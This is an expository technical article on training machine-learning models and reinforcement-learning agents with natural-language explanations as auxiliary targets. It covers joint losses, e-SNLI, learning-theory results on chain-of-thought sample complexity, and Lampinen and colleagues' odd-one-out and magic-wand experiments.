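# Natural-language explanations as auxiliary training targets

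## How a system is trained to predict explanations

In training with explanation targets, a machine learning system learns to predict both the answer to its task and a sentence that gives the reason for the answer. The task may be to classify a text, solve a word problem or steer a robot. Ordinary supervised training uses pairs of an input and a correct output. In this method, developers add an explanation to each pair because learning to predict it may improve the system's answers.

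A typical example is *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018), for which crowd workers explained the labels in a large collection of sentence pairs. A classifier has to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or leaves the matter open (neutral). In one pair, the first sentence is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the second is "An adult is walking away, empty-handed." The correct label is contradiction, and the worker's explanation was "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

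During training, the network receives the two sentences. It outputs a probability for each of the three labels and, word by word, for the text of an explanation. Training adjusts the network's weights to make both "contradiction" and the worker's explanation more probable. After training, the network receives two new sentences without an explanation and has to output only a label. In the strict form of the method, it does not write an explanation. Label-only training, the baseline in most comparisons, is the same procedure without the explanations.

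Many papers call the explanation a "rationale". *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) defines it as whatever a person would answer when asked why an input has its label. For systems that act, *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2022) requires an explanation to be text that links the situation and the agent's behaviour to the structure of the task. For example, "turning on an oven heats it up for baking" is an explanation, but "the oven is silver" is not unless the colour matters to the task.

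### The joint loss

A loss is a number that measures how wrong a system's outputs are, and training consists of changing the weights to lower it. With an explanation target the loss has two terms:

L = L_task + λ · L_explanation

*Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses exactly this form, and most other methods use a close variant. For a classifier, L_task is the cross-entropy of the label, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The loss is 0.22 when that probability is 0.8 and 4.6 when it is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

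The explanation term applies the same measure to each token (a word or piece of a word) in turn. If the input is x and the explanation consists of the tokens w₁ to wₙ, then

L_explanation = −log p(w₁ | x) − log p(w₂ | x, w₁) − … − log p(wₙ | x, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

At every position, the network receives the correct preceding words rather than its own guesses, and the explanation loss measures how well it predicts the next word. For example, after "Holds a stick implies using", the loss is small if the network gives "hands" a high probability. This rewards the exact wording that the worker chose. An equally good explanation in other words would score badly, so a good part of the loss reflects style and grammar, which have no bearing on the label.

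The weight λ sets how much the explanation loss counts. At λ = 0, the method reduces to label-only training. A large λ trains the network mainly to write explanations. A weight is hard to avoid because the two losses differ in size. Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 and each of the eleven words of the stick explanation a probability of 0.2. The label loss is then 0.22 and the explanation loss is 17.7, about eighty times as large. To address this problem, Camburu and colleagues weighted the label loss by α and the explanation loss by 1 − α. They tried values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6, which gave the best label accuracy on held-out data and corresponds to a λ of about 0.67.

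Values of λ from different papers are not comparable, however, because Camburu and colleagues add up the losses of all the words, whereas Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation*, average over tokens. For an explanation of eleven words, a weight of 0.67 on a sum has the same effect as about 7.3 on an average. Xu and colleagues settled on equal weights for three of their four models and halved the explanation weight for the fourth. Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) point out in *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* that if label and explanation tokens share one average, long explanations outweigh the label in the loss.

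How could a sentence that the network never writes in use affect its labels? The route runs through the shared representation, the internal features from which the network computes both outputs. In the simplest design, an encoder turns the input into features, a small classifier reads the label off them and a text decoder produces the explanation from them. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights alters the loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. The classifier's own weights receive a gradient from L_task only, and the decoder's own weights from L_explanation only. The encoder receives both:

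gradient for the encoder = gradient of L_task + λ · gradient of L_explanation

After training, the developers can discard the decoder, and whatever the explanations contributed remains in the encoder's weights. In the stick example, predicting "hands" requires a feature representing the fact that holding something occupies the hands, and that feature also helps predict the label. Label-only training is less likely to produce it, since the network can often get the label from a simpler cue. For example, Camburu and colleagues note that words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" appear mostly in contradictions.

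The formula doesn't guarantee a benefit, though. The network may learn separate features for the explanation and the label, in which case the second term has little effect. The two gradients may also push the encoder's weights in different directions, which can reduce accuracy.

### Auxiliary tasks

Auxiliary tasks, which a system learns only because they may help it learn the main task, were in use before they were applied to language. Caruana (1997), in *Multitask Learning*, trained neural networks with several outputs on top of one shared hidden layer. In one application, the main task was to rank pneumonia patients by their risk of dying, using 30 measurements available before admission to hospital. The database of 14,199 cases also held 35 laboratory results that doctors usually obtain only after admission. Because these results could not be inputs to a system that helps decide on admission,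 Caruana made them extra outputs and ignored them when the network was used. The network made roughly 5 to 10 per cent fewer errors than one with the main output alone, though the difference was statistically significant at only three of the five risk thresholds. When Caruana randomly reassigned the extra outputs' training values among the cases in his experiments, the advantage disappeared. This is evidence against the possibility that any additional output would have helped, for example by acting as noise.

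Researchers also use auxiliary tasks in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards instead of correct answers. At each step, the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number that is often zero. Its policy maps observations to actions, and training changes the policy to increase the total reward. Many agents also learn a value function, which estimates the reward still to come.

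Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, gave a reinforcement-learning agent several extra tasks, each with its own weight in the loss. One was to predict from three recent video frames whether the next reward would be positive, negative or zero. This task served only to shape the features it shared with the policy, and the agent did not use the predictions to choose actions. On a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, the agent with all the auxiliary tasks averaged 87 per cent of an expert human's score, compared with 54 per cent for the same kind of agent without them.

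An explanation target fits into this scheme with little change. L_task becomes the usual reinforcement-learning loss, and the agent of Lampinen and colleagues has an output for explanations next to those for policy and value. Jaderberg and colleagues took their targets from their agent's own experience with no extra effort, whereas a person or program has to supply an explanation. The explanation picks out the few features of a situation that decide the task.

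### Three arrangements

The label and the explanation can stand in different orders, and the order determines what an experiment can show.

| Arrangement | In training | In use | Explanation required in use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate-output | input → label, and input → explanation | input → label | No |
| Explain-after | input → label → explanation | input → label, then stop | No |
| Explain-before | input → explanation → label | input → explanation → label | Yes |

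In separate-output training, one network predicts both the label and the explanation from the input, and neither prediction depends on the other. Hsieh and colleagues do this without extra components by putting a short prefix before the input that names the desired output. The network learns to return a label for one prefix and an explanation for the other.

Xu and colleagues attach two output layers to one language model. Each training sequence contains the input, then the explanation, then the label. The classifier uses the model's internal state at the last input token, which depends only on that token and those before it, so it contains no information from the explanation. However, the auxiliary loss covers the whole sequence, including the input and a second copy of the label, rather than the explanation alone.

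In explain-after training, the model learns to write the label and then the explanation as one continuous text. Because a language model writes from left to right, the label is complete before the explanation begins, and the user can stop generation there. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers*, a 2023 paper, gives the label tokens at least half the weight in this arrangement because there are so few of them.

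The design of Camburu and colleagues falls between the two. Its classifier and decoder are separate, but the decoder receives the label as its first word, using the correct label in training and the predicted one in use. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) treats conditioning on the label as a separate distinction and compares explanations conditioned on the input alone with explanations conditioned on both input and label. The distinction may matter for learning, because a decoder that already has the label can infer part of the explanation from it and so depends less on label-relevant features in the encoder.

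Explain-before training reverses the order, putting the explanation before the answer. *BRIDGE* (2025) defines its loss as the loss for the explanation given the input, plus a weighted loss for the answer given both the input and the explanation. Because the model learns to answer from an explanation, it has to write one in use before it can answer. It was trained only with supplied explanations before the answer, so relying on its own is a new condition, and a mistake in the explanation can carry over into the label. Writing the explanation also takes time. Xu and colleagues found that their classifier had 96 to 142 times the throughput of the same models writing out their reasoning first.

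It is hard to tell from explain-before results whether explanations work as a training signal. If an explain-before model outperforms one trained only on labels, it may have learned better features, or it may benefit from the extra computation and intermediate text available when it answers. Worse performance is just as ambiguous. In the other two arrangements, the system in use goes straight from input to label, as a label-only system does, and only the weights differ. *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation* (2024) infers that any gain in explain-after models must therefore come from something other than explicit reasoning at the time of the answer, such as a richer training signal.

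### Targets, inputs and bottlenecks

A system can also use explanations without being trained to predict them. Hase and Bansal distinguish between explanations used as targets, as inputs and as priors. Priors constrain which models training can arrive at.

When the explanation is an input, the network computes the label from the original input and the explanation together, so it needs an explanation for every new case. Hsieh and colleagues reject this design for their purpose because a large language model would still be needed after training to write the explanations. The design can also make evaluation misleading, because people who explain a label tend to reveal it. When Camburu and colleagues trained a classifier on the human-written explanations alone, without the sentence pairs, it predicted the correct label in 96.83 per cent of test cases. A system given such explanations at test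 time may therefore look accurate when a person has effectively already labelled the cases.

Information can be more useful as something to predict than as an input. Caruana constructed an example in which a network had to compute a function of A + B, with A and B given in binary code. Adding a related function of A − B as an input left the average error almost unchanged, at 0.0647 with it and 0.0648 without. Using the same function as an extra output lowered the error to 0.0631, a small but statistically significant gain over 50 trials. The extra input was of little use because A − B has almost no correlation with A + B for random numbers. But to predict the function of A − B, the network had to decode A and B properly, which the main task also required.

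A language bottleneck goes further than using the explanation as an input, because it makes the label depend on the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues built one from two networks. The first generates an explanation of the sentence pair, and the second predicts the label from only that explanation, without any information the explanation omits. For example, "A woman is a person" correctly explains both why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and why it contradicts "There is no person in the park", so the second network cannot determine the right label from that explanation. When explanations are training targets instead, the classifier keeps access to all the features of the input, even if an explanation is vague or incomplete.

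### The question for the evidence

The expectation of a benefit rested partly on an analogy with people. Lampinen and colleagues cite experiments in which human learners generalised better after explaining material to themselves, even when nobody told them whether their explanations were right. The analogy is loose because those learners composed their own explanations in a language they already knew, while a network learns to reproduce texts it receives.

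In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) asked whether neural networks perform better if they also receive explanations of the correct labels during training. An experiment can test this by training one network to predict both labels and explanations, training another on the same examples with labels only, and comparing their label accuracy, or task success for agents. Fluent explanations are not evidence of improvement, because a network can learn to write them without classifying any better.

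If a model trained to predict both labels and explanations outperforms one trained on labels alone, the reason may just be that it had more text to learn from. To control for this, Xu and colleagues pair inputs with explanations that belong to other examples, much as Caruana shuffled his extra outputs. Camburu and colleagues train a network to reproduce the two input sentences instead of the explanation, which tests whether practice in generating text is enough to produce the improvement.

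## What learning theory says about when explanations help or harm

Explanations are worth collecting if they let a classifier reach a given accuracy from fewer examples. Learning theory offers a way to determine when this happens. It treats training as a choice among a fixed set of candidate rules, called hypotheses, and counts the examples a learner needs before it can safely choose one. *CoT Information* (Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty, 2025) applies this approach to explanations that record the steps from an input to an output. Language-model researchers call such a reasoning trace a chain of thought, or CoT.

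In their model, every hypothesis maps an input to both an output and a trace. The learner sees each training input with its correct output and trace, and it picks a hypothesis that reproduces both on every example. After training, only mistakes in the output count. The model does not specify whether a system writes the explanation before the label, after it or separately, so it applies to all three.

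### The information in a trace

Take label-only training first. Suppose that one hypothesis in the set H is correct, and call another one bad if its output is wrong on more than a share ε of inputs. A bad hypothesis gives the right output on a random example with a probability below 1 − ε, and on all of m independent examples with a probability below (1 − ε)^m. Label-only training succeeds once m is so large that probably no bad hypothesis has matched every label. A standard calculation shows that this many examples are enough:

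m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / ε

Here |H| is the number of hypotheses, δ is the accepted probability that training fails, and the logarithms are natural.

With traces, a bad hypothesis has to match the output and the trace to survive. A hypothesis that usually gives the right output for the wrong reason is hard to catch from labels, but its traces may give it away at once. Altabaa and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call CoT information. For the correct hypothesis h* and a rival h, it is

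I(h*, h) = −log P[h and h* give the same output and the same trace on a random input]

For the whole set, I(ε) is the smallest value of I(h*, h) among all the bad hypotheses. This value comes from the bad hypothesis that is hardest to catch, and it equals minus the logarithm of the share of inputs on which that hypothesis completely matches the correct one.

The proof that I(ε) determines how many examples are enough is short. By definition, a bad hypothesis matches a random example completely with a probability of at most e^(−I(ε)). The examples are independent, so it matches all m of them with a probability of at most e^(−m·I(ε)). There are fewer than |H| bad hypotheses, so the probability that any of them survives is below |H| · e^(−m·I(ε)). Setting this expression equal to δ and solving for m gives

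m = (log |H| + log(1/δ)) / I(ε)

This is the label-only formula with I(ε) in place of ε. For 1,024 hypotheses, a target error of 1 per cent and an accepted failure probability of 0.05, the numerator is 6.93 + 3.00 = 9.93. The table shows how the result depends on the share of inputs on which the output or the trace rules out each bad hypothesis.

| Share of inputs exposing each bad hypothesis | I(ε) | Examples that are enough |
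|---|---|---|
| 1% (the trace adds nothing) | 0.01 | about 990 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 95 |
| 50% | log 2 = 0.693 | 15 |
| 100% | infinite | 1 |

Fifteen examples are enough because, if each eliminates half of the remaining bad hypotheses on average, about 1,024/2¹⁵ = 0.03 of them remain, which is below the accepted 0.05. After 14 examples, about 0.06 remain. Altabaa and colleagues also proved that with fewer than log(1/δ)/I(ε) examples, some bad hypothesis still fits all the data with a probability of at least δ. By this lower bound, the 50 per cent case requires at least five examples.

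Both ends of the table correspond to simple kinds of trace. The trace adds nothing if every rule for outputs can occur with every rule for traces, because some bad hypothesis then has perfect traces and only labels can rule it out. A single example is enough if its trace states the entire rule. Between these extremes, Altabaa and colleagues consider a trace that lists the function's value on T independent inputs. One example with such a trace is worth about T label-only examples.

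The value of an explanation therefore depends on the learner's set of hypotheses as well as on the text. Suppose a network labels sentence pairs as contradictions because they contain cue words such as "nobody". If its explanations depended on the same cue, they would nearly always differ from the ones people wrote, and a few examples would rule this solution out. But if the network can use the cue for labels and compute correct explanations elsewhere in its weights, the explanations are no evidence against the cue, and training on labels alone would work just as well.

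Altabaa and colleagues tested the formula in simulations. In one, the hypotheses were finite automata, machines that read a string symbol by symbol, move from state to state and finally accept or reject the string, and the trace listed the states. For strings of ten symbols, the formula predicted that traces would reduce the number of examples needed to learn without error by a factor of about 600, and the observed factor was between 100 and 1,000. The earlier part of the state sequence was enough to give most of this reduction. In the second simulation, a rule computed each new bit from a weighted sum of the preceding eight. The predicted reduction was sixfold, and the observed reduction was fivefold. The simulated learner chose at random among all hypotheses that matched the data. Neural networks do not learn this way, so the results support the formula but are not evidence about gradient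 training.

### When the hypotheses cannot fit the traces

The results so far are for the case where one hypothesis in the set reproduces every label and every trace. In that case, adding traces never weakens the theoretical guarantee, because a hypothesis that gets the label wrong on at least a share ε of inputs can match both label and trace on at most a share 1 − ε, and −log(1 − ε) is never smaller than ε.

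This changes when the hypotheses can fit the outputs but not the traces. Altabaa and colleagues describe an extreme case in which some hypothesis predicts every output correctly, but no hypothesis reproduces any trace. Their learner minimises the number of examples on which the output or the trace is wrong. Every hypothesis fails on every example by this measure, so the learner may return any of them, including one whose outputs are all wrong. A learner that ignored the traces would keep its usual guarantee.

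Less extreme cases can also do harm. Suppose that hypothesis A gets every label right but reproduces only 20 per cent of the traces, while hypothesis B gets 10 per cent of the labels wrong but matches both label and trace in 40 per cent of cases. The learner will choose B, and more data will only make this choice more certain. For such cases Altabaa and colleagues define a second version of CoT information. It is the smallest amount by which the combined error on labels and traces exceeds the best achievable, among all hypotheses whose label error exceeds the best achievable by at least ε. The sufficient number of examples grows with one over the square of this quantity, so there is no guarantee in the extreme case, where the quantity is zero.

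Actual training is less fragile than this, because the joint loss has a separate term for the label. If label errors and trace errors are counted separately and trace errors are weighted by λ, A has a loss of 0.8λ and B has a loss of 0.1 + 0.6λ. B has the lower loss only if λ is above 0.5. The weight on the explanation can therefore determine whether explanations lower accuracy, at least when the model cannot learn to produce them. This may well be true of a small network that can label the inputs but lacks the capacity to write the text. Altabaa and colleagues leave the search for learning rules that balance the two errors to future work.

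### Longer traces

A long explanation gives a learner more to get wrong, so it might require more examples. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies this question in a model that resembles a language model. A single rule computes the next token from all the preceding ones, the system applies it T times, and the last token is the answer. The paper measures the richness of a class of such rules by its VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs to which the rules can assign yes and no in every possible combination.

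For some classes, training on labels alone needs a number of examples proportional to d · T. With traces, a number proportional to d · log T is enough. This advantage depends on using the same rule at every step. If each step had its own rule, as in an earlier model by Malach, the number of examples needed would grow in proportion to T even with traces.

Work from 2026 has largely settled how the number of examples needed depends on the trace length T. In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) proved that with traces this number need not depend on T, provided that d is finite. With labels only, essentially any rate of growth between constant and linear occurs for some class. Long traces therefore greatly reduce the number of examples needed on some tasks but make little difference on others. They also proved that no single measure of a class's complexity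 can predict when label-only growth stays below linear. *A Theory of Online Learning with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) contains a similar result for learners that predict one case at a time and then see the correct trace. This result requires the class to have a finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter condition than a finite VC dimension.

The bound of Hanneke and colleagues has an extra factor that can be exponentially large in d. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) removed it and established the best possible rate, at which learning to produce a long trace takes no more examples than learning to predict a single token. The method in that proof is impractical because it builds an enormous graph for every new input. Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser (2026), in *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging*,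 reached the same rate for two-token alphabets with a simple procedure that trains several predictors on random resamples of the data and chooses each token by majority vote. A single predictor that fits all the training traces cannot always avoid the factor log T, because it has to be right at every step. The vote succeeds as long as most of the predictors are right at each step, even if different ones are right at different steps.

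These guarantees apply less directly to explanations used purely as auxiliary targets. The learned systems in the proofs reach their answer by generating the trace step by step, as in explain-before training. A classifier that goes straight from the input to the label has to do the same computation internally, and the proofs do not show that it would learn to.

### The most that traces can save

Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel (2026), in *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning*, derived a ceiling on the benefit. They let the tokens be random, as they are when a language model samples its text. A rule produces M binary tokens in turn, and the learner has to estimate the probability that the last one is 1. The error ε is the average amount by which the estimate's cross-entropy exceeds that of the true probability. If m_label and m_trace are the numbers of examples that the best learners need with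 labels only and with traces, then

m_label(ε) ≤ (40M/ε) · (1 + m_trace(ε/24))

Training on traces can reduce the number of examples needed by a factor of at most roughly 40M/ε, compared with label-only training, when the error required of trace training is 24 times smaller. This limit also applies to systems that write no explanation when they are used, because the inequality restricts only the training data, not how a system computes its answer.

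The proof replaces the missing traces with guesses. Suppose some learner succeeds with n traces. Without them, one can take n inputs and run the learner on every possible set of traces. The n traces contain nM binary tokens, so this takes 2^(nM) runs and produces a list of 2^(nM) predictors. One run uses the true traces, so the list probably contains a good predictor. One can then use further labelled examples to combine the list into a single predictor that is nearly as good. The number of these examples grows with the logarithm of the list's length divided by ε, which is about nM/ε. Doron-Arad and colleagues repeat the guessing on three independent groups of inputs to make success likely enough.

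For 20 steps and an error of 0.01, the upper bound on the saving is a factor of 80,000, which is too high to rule out much in practice. The bound cannot be much lower in general, because Doron-Arad and colleagues constructed classes in which the saving is proportional to M/ε. Some change in accuracy, like the one from ε to ε/24, is also necessary, because they found classes for which the saving at exactly equal accuracy exceeds any given multiple of M/ε. These classes are artificial and depend on the chosen ε.

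They also analyzed a more natural case, in which one logistic rule computes each token's probability from the previous d tokens. When the number of steps is d², learning takes at most about d/ε examples with traces and at most about d²/ε with labels only, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If d is 100, the bound with traces is therefore about a hundred times smaller.

### Few examples, hard computation

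With 100 traces of 20 tokens each, the guessing procedure in this proof would have to try 2²⁰⁰⁰ combinations, which is infeasible. So a task can be learnable in principle from few labelled examples even when no feasible computation finds the solution. Traces may help with the computation even where they hardly reduce the number of examples needed.

Parity over a hidden subset of bits is a clear case. The input is a string of d bits, and the label indicates whether an unknown half of them contains an odd or even number of ones. With 32 bits, there are about 601 million possible subsets of 16. Every wrong subset gives the wrong label on exactly half of all inputs. By the formula for CoT information, 34 labelled examples without traces are therefore enough to identify the right subset with 95 per cent probability. In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies,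 Levine and Shashua (2022) trained a Transformer the size of BERT-base on this task, but it had learned nothing after more than two million steps.

Gradient training fails here because it depends on gradual improvement. Changing any one of the 16 relevant bits flips the label, so a network that uses 15 of them predicts no better than one that uses none. Wies and colleagues therefore added intermediate targets, so that the network predicts the parities of pairs of relevant bits, then of groups of four and eight, and finally of all 16. Each of these 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 targets, including the label, depends on only two earlier values. With these targets, the same kind of Transformer learned the task easily.

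For a simple recurrent network, Wies and colleagues proved that the number of training steps grows only polynomially with d when the intermediate targets are available. Without them, ordinary full-batch gradient descent needs exponentially many steps. Other algorithms can learn parity efficiently by solving linear equations to find the subset. Their general theorem covers every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. A circuit of logic gates can represent any such function, and a network can learn it efficiently if the value of every gate serves as a target. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, these include functions that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from labels alone.

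This is a strong argument for intermediate steps, but it supports explain-before training more than the strict auxiliary method. When making a prediction, Wies and colleagues' network outputs each intermediate value and takes it as input before computing the next. Its final error is at most the sum of the steps' errors, so 15 steps with an error of 0.1 per cent each give at most 1.5 per cent. The proof also requires a target for every gate, whereas a person's explanation usually mentions only one or two decisive facts. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small fixed number of intermediate targets could have a similar effect.

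Even correct and complete traces can fail to make learning computationally easier if they follow different methods. Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, considered two sources that always reach the same answer by different steps. Learning from either source alone is easy. But if each source explains only some of the inputs, and it is hard to predict from an input which source would explain it, then under cryptographic assumptions there are tasks on which no efficient learner does noticeably better than guessing, even if every training trace is marked with its source. The learner can fit one rule to each source, but each rule is reliable only on the kind of input that its source explained, and the learner cannot tell which rule to use for a new input. The obstacle is computation, since a moderate number of labels would be enough to learn the same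 class of rules if computing time were unlimited.

In a related setting, where both sources contribute at random to an unlabelled mixture, a small set of traces from one source can make learning efficient again. These are worst-case results, and ordinary tasks may be much easier. Still, they are a reason to expect that explanations from many crowd workers who argue in different ways will be harder to learn from than the same number in one consistent style.

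### Free wording, wrong explanations and separate weights

Written explanations differ from the traces in these models in several ways, most obviously in their wording. In the theory of CoT information, a hypothesis produces exactly one trace for each input, and any paraphrase of the worker's text counts as an error. No such hypothesis can exactly reproduce a large collection of freely worded explanations, so they fall under the case where traces may do harm. Doron-Arad and colleagues allow for varied wording by making traces random, but only if some rule in the class produces the different wordings with the right probabilities. Hanneke and colleagues assume a single correct answer to each input and leave tasks with several acceptable outputs as an open problem.

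If a learner accepts only hypotheses that match every trace, one wrong explanation will make it reject the correct hypothesis. If 1 per cent of explanations are wrong, a set of 15 has a 14 per cent chance of containing at least one error, nearly three times the 5 per cent failure probability in the worked example. The version of CoT information for traces that no hypothesis fits covers such errors, but it generally requires more examples, and nobody has yet proved a matching lower bound for it.

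The theory is also of little help in predicting whether a network will use separate weights for labels and explanations. A network that does so resembles the class in which every rule for outputs can occur with every rule for traces, where explanations add nothing. Researchers suspect that this separation causes weak results in some robot policies trained on written reasoning. Whether it occurs depends on the architecture and on which solution gradient descent finds. CoT information describes neither, because it is a property of the set of hypotheses and the distribution of inputs.

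## Simulated agents that learned relations and causes by predicting explanations

In a simulated world, a program with access to the correct answer can generate an explanation for every choice an agent makes, without mistakes and always in the same wording. Researchers can then train otherwise identical agents with and without the explanations. Lampinen and colleagues did this to test whether explanation targets help an agent learn a relation between several objects, or which feature of an object causes a reward, both of which are hard to learn from rewards alone.

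### The odd-one-out task

The agent is in a room with four objects and has to choose the one that differs from all the others in some feature. The objects might be these:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Texture | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | purple | pentagon | striped | large |
| 2 | green | pentagon | striped | small |
| 3 | purple | triangle | solid | small |
| 4 | purple | triangle | solid | large |

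Object 2 is the odd one out because it is the only green object. All the other features come in pairs, such as two pentagons and two triangles, or two large objects and two small ones. The agent therefore has to compare all four objects. If it saw only the first three, the answer could be object 1 as the only large one, object 2 as the only green one or object 3 as the only triangle. Leaving out any other object creates a similar ambiguity. Memorising particular features doesn't help, because green may belong to a pair in the next episode (one round of the task).

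In the two-dimensional version, the agent moves around a nine-by-nine grid and sees the whole room from above. The objects vary in colour (19 options), shape (11), texture (6) and type of position (4), such as in a corner or against a wall. The agent has 128 steps and chooses an object by walking onto its square. It receives a reward of 1 for choosing the odd one out and 0 for any other object.

In the three-dimensional version, the agent sees the room from its own viewpoint and chooses an object by grabbing it. The objects vary in size instead of shape. The agent often cannot see all four objects at once, so it has to compare what it sees with what it remembers. In both versions, a random choice is right 25 per cent of the time.

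### The agent and its two kinds of text

Lampinen and colleagues built the agent from standard parts. A visual encoder turns each image into a list of numbers. A Transformer, the agent's memory, combines these numbers with information from earlier steps, including the last reward. Separate small networks then compute the policy, the value and a sentence from the memory's output.

This is separate-output training in which the outputs share the encoder and the memory. The weight λ of the explanation loss was 0.033 in most experiments and 0.2 in the hardest one. Lampinen and colleagues chose these values to make the explanation loss about as large as the reinforcement-learning losses early in training.

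The agent learned to predict two kinds of sentence. Whenever it was next to an object, the target was a list of the object's properties, such as "This is a red horizontal-striped triangle in-the-corner". After it chose an object, the target explained why the choice was right or wrong. For a right choice, the explanation was a sentence like "Correct because it is uniquely horizontal-striped". For a wrong choice, it listed all the features the object shared with others. An example from the slides of Lampinen and colleagues, which fits object 1 in the table, is "Incorrect, other objects are large, purple, striped, or pentagons".

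Lampinen and colleagues count a property sentence as an explanation, even though it gives no reason for anything, because it identifies the features that matter to the task. They acknowledge that the boundary of what counts as an explanation is vague. Some later agents predict only a description of their own situation, as in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (Nasir, James and colleagues, 2026).

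After each choice, the episode in the two-dimensional environment continued for up to 16 steps so that the agent could practise predicting the explanation. Agents without explanation targets had the same extra time. The extra time probably made little difference, because agents learned only slightly more slowly when given a single step.

### Learning the relation

Agents trained with explanation targets chose the right object in 91.3 per cent of two-dimensional episodes, compared with 61.9 per cent for agents trained without them. In three dimensions, the figures were 92.7 and 29.5 per cent. Lampinen and colleagues trained each kind of agent five times in two dimensions and three times in three dimensions, using a different seed each time to vary the random choices made in training. The standard deviation between seeds, which shows how much the results depend on chance, was at most 2.2 percentage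 points. This is small compared with the gaps of 29 and 63 points.

The training settings do not seem to have disadvantaged the reward-only agents. Lampinen and colleagues tuned the learning rate in both environments, and in the 3D one they gave the reward-only agents a lower rate because those agents otherwise scored below chance.

Agents trained only on reward learned to find the odd one out when it differed in position and partly learned to when it differed in colour, the two features that are easiest for a neural network to pick up. They made almost no progress on shape and texture. Agents also trained to predict explanations learned all four features.

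To see whether this depended on the difficulty of the task, Lampinen and colleagues trained agents on simpler versions with two seeds each. When only position and colour could be relevant, explanations made no difference. When only shape and texture could be relevant, explanations still made learning much faster, but the reward-only agents made some progress too, whereas they had made none on these features when position and colour could also be relevant. This suggests that an agent that already earns many rewards from the easy features may have too little incentive to learn the others, rather than simply finding them too hard to see. However, the simpler tasks gave the agents fewer features to compare, which may account for part of the difference.

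The reward for this task is sparse. It has two possible values, comes once per episode and does not indicate which feature mattered. A property sentence in two dimensions picks out one of 19 × 11 × 6 × 4 = 5,016 combinations of features, and the agent must predict one whenever it stands next to an object. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the amount of information in the targets, a possibility that some of the controls address.

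### Features that always occur together

In another experiment, the training rewards were consistent with three different rules. During training, one object was unique in colour, shape and texture, while the other three matched one another in all of these, so an agent could earn every reward by following any one of the three features. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape, a third a unique texture, and the fourth had no unique feature. The agent's choice therefore showed which feature it followed.

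Lampinen and colleagues trained one group of agents without explanations and three groups with explanations that mentioned only one feature. Each group had three seeds, and the reward rule was the same for every group.

| Feature in the explanations | Chose unique colour | Chose unique shape | Chose unique texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 24.2% | 15.4% |
| Colour | 95.5% | – | – |
| Shape | – | 87.5% | – |
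| Texture | – | – | 86.2% |

Agents trained without explanations preferred colour, the easiest of the three features, while those trained with explanations followed the explained feature more than 85 per cent of the time.

The training data did not require this, since a network with separate weights for text and choices could have described shapes correctly and still chosen by colour. The agents mostly did not do that, so their policy must have used features they had learned for predicting the text. This is some of the most direct evidence that explanation targets can work through a shared representation.

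The result also means that wrong explanations can do damage. Three groups of agents learned three different rules from the same kind of rewards, and a developer would normally want only one of them. An explanation that named the wrong feature would presumably have taught the agent the wrong rule just as reliably. The same problem arises in language tasks, where a misleading cue can predict the label throughout the training data.

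### Finding a cause with a magic wand

In the wand experiments, unlike the earlier tasks, an agent cannot work out the answer just by looking at the objects. It has to find out which dimension (colour, shape or texture) is relevant, because it gets a reward only for choosing an object that is unique in that dimension. The relevant dimension stays the same for all four trials of an episode, each with a new set of objects, and changes from episode to episode.

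In each of the first three trials, the agent can use a "magic wand" once to change the colour, shape or texture of an object next to it. No object is unique at the start, so the agent cannot earn a reward without the wand. In the fourth trial the wand does not work, and three of the objects are each unique in a different dimension. A correct choice earns a reward of 1 in the first three trials and 10 in the fourth.

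Suppose that colour is the relevant dimension. A successful episode could then go like this:

| Trial | Objects at the start | What the agent does | Reward | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four red striped squares | Turns one into a triangle and picks it | 0 | Shape does not count |
| 2 | Four blue solid triangles | Makes one striped and picks it | 0 | Texture does not count, so colour must |
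| 3 | Four green solid squares | Turns one purple and picks it | 1 | Colour counts |
| 4 | One object with a unique colour, one with a unique shape, one with a unique texture and one with no unique feature | Picks the one with the unique colour | 10 | |

In each of the first three trials, the agent changes one feature, keeps the others fixed and observes whether it gets a reward. It has to intervene because the objects look the same whichever feature determines the reward. When Lampinen and colleagues write that agents learned causal structure, they mean that the agents learned to run such experiments and use the results. This is a narrow form of causal learning, because there are only three possible causes and the designers built the tool for testing each one.

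In a harder version, the features come in pairs. If two objects are red and two are blue, for example, the agent can turn one red object blue, which leaves the other as the only red one. The agent then has to pick an object that it did not change. The agents also trained on levels where some features came in pairs and others were all the same, which made the transition to the hardest levels easier.

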